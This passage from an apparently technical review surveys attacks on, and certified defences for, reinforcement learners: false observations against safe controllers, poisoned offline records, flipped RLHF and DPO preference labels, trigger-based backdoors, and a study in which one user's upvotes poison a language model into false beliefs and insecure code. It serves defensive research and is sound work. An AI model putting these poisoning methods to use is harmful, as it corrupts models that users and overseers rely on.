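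Fan and colleagues then attacked the controllers that Liu and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. In DroneRun, the controllers trained against the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks had costs of 108 and 210, higher than the ordinary controller's 66. The test was harsh because it allowed changes of 0.10, four times the 0.025 that Liu and colleagues report using to train their drones. The best version of another method, which penalises the controller for reacting differently to similar observations, reduced the cost to 0 but earned only about half the normal reward.

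The ranking of defences depended on the attack. In CarCircle, the same version had a cost of 0.8 against Fan and colleagues' attacker, but Liu and colleagues had measured a cost of 91 for this method under their maximum-cost attack, even though that attack made smaller changes to the observations.

A simple safety margin also helped. Some CarRun controllers, trained with a different algorithm, drove more slowly and earned 7% to 15% less reward. They had no cost when observations were changed by up to 0.10. Under changes of 0.20, their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster controller.

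### Changes that build up over time

Attackers can also make each false observation depend on the one before, so the distortion builds up gradually. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains controllers to withstand such attacks. A network estimates the highest cost that false observations could lead to, and training keeps this estimate below the limit. Two further constraints make the sequence of rewards harder for an attacker to predict.

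The table compares their method with the older adversarial training, which uses the maximum-cost attack.

| Task | Gradual attack: no defence | Gradual attack: older training | Gradual attack: TCRL | Maximum-cost attack: older training | Maximum-cost attack: TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
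| Car-Run | 30.8 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Xu and colleagues report that TCRL reduces cost by a factor of up to 190.77, but that is in Car-Run and relative to training on random noise. Relative to the older adversarial training, the largest reduction is a factor of about 19, in Ball-Run. The older training still does better than TCRL in all four tasks against the attack used to train it.

The cost estimate seems to provide most of the safety. Removing it raised the cost in Ball-Run from 1.6 to 27.6. Removing the two constraints on rewards raised the cost only to 2.7 and mainly lowered the reward.

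### Surviving an attack is not a proof

Testing cannot prove that a controller withstands every attack, and controllers that look robust in small tests can collapse when researchers search harder. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tried 2,328 attackers against each method in each environment, while earlier studies used 30, 50 or 216. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, the reward of a controller trained with one established robust method fell from 5,666 to −89. The study measured lost reward but did not measure safety separately.

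Training a controller under a robustness constraint does not guarantee that it will meet the constraint when attacked. One of Andam and colleagues' methods aims to keep the reward lost under attack below a chosen share of the normal reward. They set this share to 20% for the one-legged robot Hopper, but the strongest attack reduced the reward by 53%. Their training algorithm omits some terms of the proved bound and estimates others from the data.

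During training, an attacker can plant unsafe behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger enters the observations, as in *PNAct* (2025). Tests can miss this behaviour too.

### Adding noise to obtain a guarantee

A certificate covers every attack up to a stated size, including attacks not yet invented. Some certificates for deployed controllers prove that the action at each step stays the same. If this fails at even one step, they may give no useful guarantee about the whole episode, even though a wrong action can matter little, as in the video game Pong when the ball is far away. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) certify the outcome of the episode directly.

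Their method, *policy smoothing*, adds fresh random noise to every observation before the controller sees it. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\delta_t$ is the opponent's change at step $t$, the certificate limits the total over the episode:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert\delta_t\rVert_2^2} \ \le\ B.$$

Suppose the smoothed controller succeeds with probability $p$ when nobody attacks. Under any such attack, it succeeds with probability at least

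$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$.

The simple proof of this kind of result comes from image classification. Adding noise to the true image and to the altered image produces two round clouds of the same shape, one shifted from the other by a fixed amount. If the clouds overlap a lot, the classifier's answers cannot differ much between them.

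In an episode, the opponent can see how the controller acts at the first step, infer something about the noise it received, and choose the next change accordingly. The shift then depends on earlier noise, so the altered observations no longer form a round cloud, and the simple proof fails. Kumar and colleagues repair it in three steps:

1. For any opponent that makes random choices, there is one that makes no random choices and does at least as much damage.
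2. With round Gaussian noise, the worst possible damage depends only on the size of a shift and not on its direction. Working backwards from the last step, they show that spreading the budget over the episode cannot lower the worst-case bound below that for an opponent who spends it all on one number in the first observation.
3. That opponent produces a fixed shift, so the simple calculation applies again.

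The bound is tight, because they construct a one-step game in which the success probability falls exactly this far.

Kumar and colleagues use the theorem to certify reward, but it holds for any yes-or-no outcome of an episode. "Success" can therefore mean that the robot never crashed. The formula then gives these guarantees:

| Probability of no crash without attack | $B = \sigma/2$ | $B = \sigma$ | $B = 2\sigma$ |
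|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87% | 74% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 86% |

Certificates cover much smaller attacks than those in the experiments above. An opponent who changes a single sensor value by 0.05 at each of 300 steps has a total of $0.05 \times \sqrt{300} \approx 0.87$. To keep $B$ at $\sigma$, the designer would have to add noise with standard deviation 0.87, about 17 times the change at each step. Changing more sensor values increases the total further.

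Kumar and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for smoothed controllers on short tasks. When balancing a pole or playing one round of Pong, these controllers were guaranteed to perform better than undefended ones did under an actual attack. The guarantees did not scale to a full game of Pong.

Noise also makes a controller worse at its task. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), smoothing with $\sigma = 0.10$ lowered every method's success rate without attacks to about 65%. The researchers therefore chose to deploy the controller without the noise, so the certificate does not apply to the deployed version.

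More cautious training can improve the guarantee. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) trained controllers to avoid variable rewards as well as low ones. This generally raised the certified reward, especially for larger attacks, but too much caution lowered it again. In one task, the controller decides when to repair a machine that gradually wears out. A cautious controller repairs it earlier, so a slightly false reading is less likely to change the decision. However, their derivation assumes that the opponent alters only the first observation, whereas Kumar and colleagues' proof also covers opponents who adapt at later steps.

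Kumar and colleagues' proof does not require the policy to stay fixed during the run, so in principle it also covers an agent that is still learning, as long as the opponent falsifies only the agent's observations and stays within the total budget. But to estimate $p$, the designer would have to repeat the whole learning process many times, including any crashes, which is practical only in a simulator.

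## How far poisoned demonstrations, records and human judgements can be tolerated

A learner can avoid dangerous trials altogether by learning from a fixed record, such as logs of an expert driving the rover. This is called offline reinforcement learning. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that it is considered safer in fields such as health care, where trial and error could hurt someone.

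The drawback of learning only from logs is that the learner cannot check a suspicious entry. Suppose a rover's logs contain a single drive across a steep slope, and it ended well. A rover that explores could approach the slope carefully and take its own readings, but a learner that has only the logs must either believe the entry or discard it. If it discards everything unusual, it also loses the honest records of rare dangers. The attacker can also study the whole record before deciding what to change. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 proof that, in linear MDPs, offline learning is harder to protect against poisoning than online learning.

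### Policies that vote

COPA, the method of Wu and colleagues, limits how much of the learner a false entry can reach.

1. Assign each trajectory (the record of one run) to one of $u$ parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on that trajectory.
2. Train a separate policy on each part.
3. In each state, let the policies vote, and take the action with the most votes.

If the attacker adds or deletes a trajectory, only the policy for that part changes. A replacement counts as two changes, because the old and new trajectories may belong to different parts. Each changed policy can move one vote from the winner to a rival, which shortens the lead by two. If $n_a$ is the number of votes for the winning action $a$, the action stays the same under up to

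$$\bar K = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - \max_{a' \neq a}\big(n_{a'} + \mathbf{1}[a' < a]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes. The term $\mathbf{1}[a' < a]$ is 1 if the rival $a'$ would win a tie, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 50 policies vote on what the rover should do at the top of a slope. Braking gets 34 votes, turning gets 12 and accelerating gets 4, and braking wins ties, so $\bar K = (34-12)/2 = 11$. After 11 changes, the worst result is a tie at 23 votes each, and the rover still brakes. A twelfth change could make it turn. The vote therefore withstands 11 added or deleted trajectories, or five replaced ones, whatever the attacker writes in them. Wu and colleagues proved that this number cannot be raised without further assumptions, because for some learning algorithms one more change is enough to alter the chosen action.

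In practice the designer has only the record after any tampering, but the argument also works in reverse. If the votes from that record give $\bar K = 11$ and the attacker made at most 11 changes, the original record would have led to the same action. That action can still be unsafe, because if most of the policies learn to accelerate from the honest logs, the certificate guarantees only that tampering within this limit would not change that choice.

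Voting among policies is least robust when the vote is close. In one example from the COPA paper, six policies split three to three in the current state, so a single change can alter the action. Over the last seven states, the same policies cast 36 votes for one action and 6 for the other, and a learner that adds up these votes withstands two changes. If the learner also chooses how many states to count, it withstands only one, because the attacker can influence that choice too. Adding up votes helps only when the right action changes slowly. In tests, it helped in the video game Freeway, where the player crosses a road, but it often did worse than voting on the current state alone in the game Breakout and in a highway driving simulator.

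Wu and colleagues also compute a minimum total reward by following every sequence of actions that the attacker could cause. The search requires an environment without randomness, and the number of sequences grows exponentially. According to Liu and colleagues, it covers only the first 400 of 2,000 steps in Freeway and the first 75 of 600 in Breakout.

The proof for a single action does not depend on how each policy learns, so it also covers policies that imitate demonstrations. A malicious demonstrator may supply many demonstrations, so the designer should put all the demonstrations from one person into the same part of the data. With 50 demonstrators and one part for each, every person controls one vote. If all 50 policies would brake without an attack, 24 malicious demonstrators cannot change the action. In a state where honest policies would split 30 to 20, five can force a tie. The tolerable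 number of malicious demonstrators therefore depends on how much honest demonstrators agree, and is 24 of 50 in the first case but only four of 50 in the second. An attacker who signs up under several names gets several votes.

### Noise during training

Liu and colleagues instead train with *differential privacy*, a technique designed to protect the people whose data a system uses. It adds random noise to each training update, so that changing a few records barely changes the probability of any outcome. If an episode's total reward lies between 0 and $b$, and $J$ is the expected reward when nobody tampers, then the expected reward after tampering is at least

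$$e^{-\varepsilon}\,(J - b\,\delta).$$

Both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ depend on the noise and grow with the number of records the attacker changes. With $b = 20$, $J = 16$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the minimum is about 9.7.

Liu and colleagues used a record of two million steps for each test environment. In Freeway, their guarantee preserves at least half the reward when an attacker poisons 7.17% of the trajectories, or about 70 of 976. In Breakout, the figure is 2.05%, or about 75 of 3,648. They report 0.008% for COPA in Freeway, but this is less than a tenth of one trajectory, so the comparison is hard to interpret. COPA also certifies the reward of a single run rather than an average.

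The comparison for single actions is clearer. The table gives results for DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning. The last column shows how many changed trajectories the chosen action withstands, averaged over all steps.

| Game | Method | Reward without attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No defence | 20.1 | none certified |
| Freeway | COPA, 50 parts | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Noise level 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
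| Freeway | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | No defence | 385.4 | none certified |
| Breakout | COPA, 50 parts | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

At a similar reward, training with noise withstands almost six times as many changes as voting does in Freeway, but only slightly more in Breakout, where 7.6 changes are about 0.2% of the record. Training with noise also works for continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, for which COPA's vote is not defined. On the simulated robot Half Cheetah, adding noise lowered the normal reward from 96.5 to between 83 and 91.

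The lemma from Liu and colleagues also gives an *upper* limit of $e^{\varepsilon}J + b\,\delta$, which may be more useful for safety than the lower limit, though they don't apply it to harm. It holds for any bounded quantity, including the probability of a crash. If a rover trained on unpoisoned records crashes in 1% of episodes, then with $\varepsilon = 0.69$ and $\delta = 0.001$ the attacker can raise this to at most 2.1%. The same $\varepsilon$ would allow the attacker to halve the reward. Both limits apply to averages over the randomness in training, so the policy the designer deploys could be worse.

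### How comparisons become a reward model

Many agents learn from people who look at two examples of behaviour and say which is better. This is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual model assumes that each behaviour has a hidden reward $r$, and that a person prefers A to B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

With equal rewards this is 50%. If A leads by 1 it is 73%, and if A leads by 2 it is 88%.

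The learner looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. If 88 of 100 people prefer the valley route to the ridge, it infers that the valley's reward is about 2 higher. An attacker who flips 38 of those 88 answers makes the routes look equally good. The reward is usually a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from the edge, so the learner can score routes that nobody has compared. It then trains a policy to earn a high reward under this model.

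### When a fixed share of the comparisons is false

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can inspect the whole record and alter a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons in any way, including the descriptions of the behaviours. (This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the one in differential privacy.) The learner first filters out records with extreme features. It then fits the reward model, keeps the fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of comparisons that fit best, refits the model to those, and repeats until the fit stops improving.

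With 100 comparisons and $\varepsilon = 10\%$, the learner sets aside the ten least plausible answers. Some of these will be honest, since people sometimes choose the worse option, and some false answers will look plausible enough to stay. The learner then trains the policy with an offline method that tolerates some false data.

How much damage remains depends on what the honest part of the record covers. The table shows only the dependence on $\varepsilon$.

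| What the record covers | Loss grows as | $\varepsilon = 1\%$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every kind of behaviour | almost $\varepsilon$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Mainly what the best policy does, under one technical condition | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Mainly what the best policy does, under another condition | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 | 0.1 |

The factors in front of the $\varepsilon$ terms are large. In the second row, the bound on the loss is of order $H^2 d^{3/2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for episodes of $H$ steps, $d$ features and a share $\varepsilon$ of false comparisons. With $H = d = 10$, this is about $3{,}200\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, while the largest possible loss in the model is about 63. Ignoring constants, the bound is below that maximum only if fewer than about four comparisons in 10,000 are false. Collecting more data doesn't help if the false share stays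 the same.

The first row requires a record that covers every kind of behaviour, which is awkward for a method that is supposed to avoid danger. Such a record may have to include dangerous behaviour, so someone must have driven near the craters or simulated doing so.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extend these results to several agents with their own preferences, such as self-driving cars on the same road. They measure how much the agents could gain in total if each changed its strategy while the others kept theirs. With $n$ agents, this total is almost of order $n\varepsilon$ if the record covers everything, and of order $n\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it covers only a stable set of strategies and each agent's departures from it. Both results require an impractical amount of computation, but a faster method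 achieves the $n\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ rate under a looser definition of stability.

### False answers that arrive during learning

In Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, the learner chooses which two actions to compare in each round. The opponent sees the pair and the person's true answer, then decides whether to flip it, and may do so at most $C$ times. The learner gives less weight to comparisons that are unlike those it has seen before, as several of the methods for false rewards do. Its regret is of order

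$$\frac{d\sqrt{T} + dC}{\kappa}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the lowest slope of the preference curve over the range of possible rewards. Di and colleagues proved that no learner can do much better.

Dividing by $\kappa$ matters because the curve is almost flat where people nearly always agree. Suppose 1,000 people compare two routes. If they split 500 to 500, seven flipped answers change the estimated lead by 0.03. If they split 993 to 7, seven flips change it by 0.7. With ten features, a million rounds and 1,000 flips, the bound is about 190,000 if one action can lead another by at most 2, and about three million if the maximum lead is 5. Di and colleagues have a second algorithm that removes $\kappa$ from the $\sqrt{T}$ term, but the amount each false answer adds to the bound still depends on $\kappa$.

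### Flipped labels without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model to make preferred answers more likely, without using a reward model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* analyses a simplified version in which the model's scores are weighted sums of features. In this version, flipping one label pushes the training in a fixed direction by a fixed amount, however far the training has progressed. The attacker must therefore find a set of labels to flip whose combined effect is the push it wants.

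It also follows that an attack with too few flips must fail. Let $g$ measure how strongly the honest data pull the model away from the attacker's target. Each flip can push the model toward the target by at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is a DPO setting, so the attacker needs at least $g/(2\beta)$ flips. If $g = 20$ and $\beta = 1$, nine flips are not enough. Attacks are harder still when the comparisons differ from one another, because their pushes then point in different directions and add up to less.

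Finding the smallest set of comparisons to flip is NP-hard in general, but fast approximate methods succeeded in small tests. In one test with 50 real comparisons, the researchers chose a target that seven flips could reach. Two methods found those seven, and after retraining, the model was about 19 times as far from the honest version as from the target.

The defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* uses the same fact. The size of a push does not depend on which answer won, so the designer can compute it without knowing whether the label is true. If the attacker can flip at most $K$ labels, the designer removes the $K$ comparisons with the largest possible pushes, since these would do the most damage if their labels were false. Unlike the method of Mandal and colleagues, which discards comparisons whose labels look false, this selection does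 not depend on the labels, so an attacker cannot influence it by flipping them.

Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, the attacker can flip 50, and the largest pushes are 2. Without trimming, the flips can shift the average by up to 0.1. If trimming removes the 50 comparisons with the largest pushes and the largest remaining push is 0.5, the flips can shift the average by at most $50 \times 0.5/950 \approx 0.026$. Trimming introduces a bias even without an attack, because the removed comparisons may be the most informative. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

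The researchers tested this on 160,000 real comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, and measured how far the trained model ended up from one trained on honest labels. When the attacker flipped the labels with the largest pushes, removal cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the defence's best case, because those are the comparisons it removes. Against an attacker with a particular target, the distance fell only from 0.130 to 0.118, compared with a model that had the same penalty for moving far from its starting point. When the attacker flipped fewer labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack. The guarantee requires a correct upper limit on the number of flips, and it doesn't cover the deep networks behind real language models.

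### One user's votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether an ordinary user could change a language model for everyone. They considered an attacker who can only write prompts and vote answers up or down. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes gives a false answer, then upvotes that answer. The company later trains the model on everyone's votes.

The simulated attack targeted small open models of about seven billion parameters. In the main experiments, 200 of 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. The model then chose a false statement about an invented animal in 51% to 65% of two-option questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 81%. When the model wrote code for certain tasks, 60% of its solutions contained the security flaw the attacker voted for. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so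 a routine check might miss the attack.

Honest votes did little to dilute the effect. With 100 false examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alexandra Souly and colleagues that likewise found that the number of poisoned training examples mattered more than their share. A likely reason is the coverage problem again: honest answers protect a learner only on the questions they address, and these honest votes were about other subjects. The attacker supplied only 1% of all the feedback, but nearly all of the feedback on the subject it targeted.

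The results were much weaker outside two-option questions. When asked open questions about the invented animal or the news, the model went back to its original answers in all the tests with up to 5,000 examples. In a preliminary test where half of 10,000 examples were false, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Most experiments used KTO, which trains on single votes. With DPO, the effect was only about 11% in two-option questions and 5% in open ones. This difference in size suggests that the training method matters a great deal, although Hillel and colleagues present the DPO results as evidence that the weakness does not depend on it. They could not test the filters that commercial systems may apply to user feedback.

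A company could adapt COPA's idea by putting all of one user's votes into the same part of the data, so that each user could affect only one of many separately trained models. However, training many large models would be expensive, and attackers can open several accounts.

### Raters who want the policy to suit them

Some raters lie to get a policy that suits them rather than to do harm, much as the poachers in the security games hid their preferences to get a better schedule. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies such raters. One of its examples, adapted here to the rover, has two raters and two routes. Rater 1 cares only about speed and rater 2 only about safety.

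| Route | Speed | Safety | Total value to both raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ridge | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the learner chooses the valley. Suppose rater 1 instead answers as if it disliked safety as much as it likes speed. Its apparent value for the valley falls to 0, while its value for the ridge stays at 0.75. The apparent totals are then 0.5 for the valley and 0.75 for the ridge, so the learner takes the ridge. Rater 1 gains 0.25, and the safety score drops to 0.

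With more raters, a single liar can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case by exaggerating about a feature that none of the raters really cares about.

A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by lying, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with $k$ raters, a strategyproof method can end up with only $1/k$ of the best possible average value, even with unlimited data. The reason is that, as Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved, a voting rule that never rewards lying must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. The fixed voter may want something worthless to everybody else, and the two options may both be bad.

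Their own method leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case, given the uncertainty in those estimates.

Suppose three raters give safety weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is 0.53, and the first rater can pull it below zero by claiming a weight of −5. The median is 0.5, and the same lie doesn't change it. The first rater can move the median only by claiming more than 0.5, which pushes it further from what that rater wants. If malicious raters are fewer than half of all raters, they also cannot push the median outside the range of the honest weights.

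The argument requires that the learner can adjust each feature independently. In the example with two routes it can't, because more speed means less safety. When the condition holds and each rater answers $n$ comparisons, a rater can gain at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$ by lying, times a factor for how well the comparisons cover all possible policies. The policy's loss is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

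again ignoring how well the data cover the best policy. With four features, 25 raters and 10,000 comparisons each, the terms are 0.4 and 0.5. With 100 raters, the first falls to 0.2 but the second rises to 2, so extra raters help only if everyone answers many more questions.

The first term also assumes that the median approaches the average as more raters join. If 51 of 100 raters give safety a weight of 0 and the other 49 give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.49 but the median is 0. A slim majority indifferent to safety can therefore remove it from the policy even if every rater is honest.

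### Which defences need the false data to be fixed in advance

Most of these defences assume that the false data are in place before the learner starts. The attacker may know the method and the whole record, but it cannot react to what the learner does.

| Defence | Limit on the attacker | When the attacker must act |
|---|---|---|
| Voting (Wu and colleagues) | Number of changed trajectories | Before training |
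| Training with noise (Liu and colleagues) | Number of changed trajectories or steps | Before training, but possibly while the record is growing |
| Trimmed reward model (Mandal and colleagues; Nika and colleagues) | Share of altered comparisons | Before training, after seeing the whole record |
| Trimmed DPO (*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*) | Number of flipped labels | Before training |
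| Median of raters (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Each rater controls only its own answers | Before training, with one set of false preferences per rater |
| Weighted comparisons (Di and colleagues) | Number of flipped answers | In each round, after seeing the pair and the true answer |

The noise-based defence allows for an attacker who watches the record grow and alters later steps in response to earlier ones, but that attacker reacts to whoever is collecting the data, not to the learner. The certificates of Bose and colleagues cover an attacker who watches the training, but only for simple models and only when the honest data do not depend on the learner.

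A company that retrains its model on users' votes meets neither condition. After each update, an attacker can see which votes worked and then cast new ones. The false votes also change the model that produces the next answers, so they influence what honest users see and vote on. COPA's argument does not hold here, because it assumes that all the honest records stay the same.
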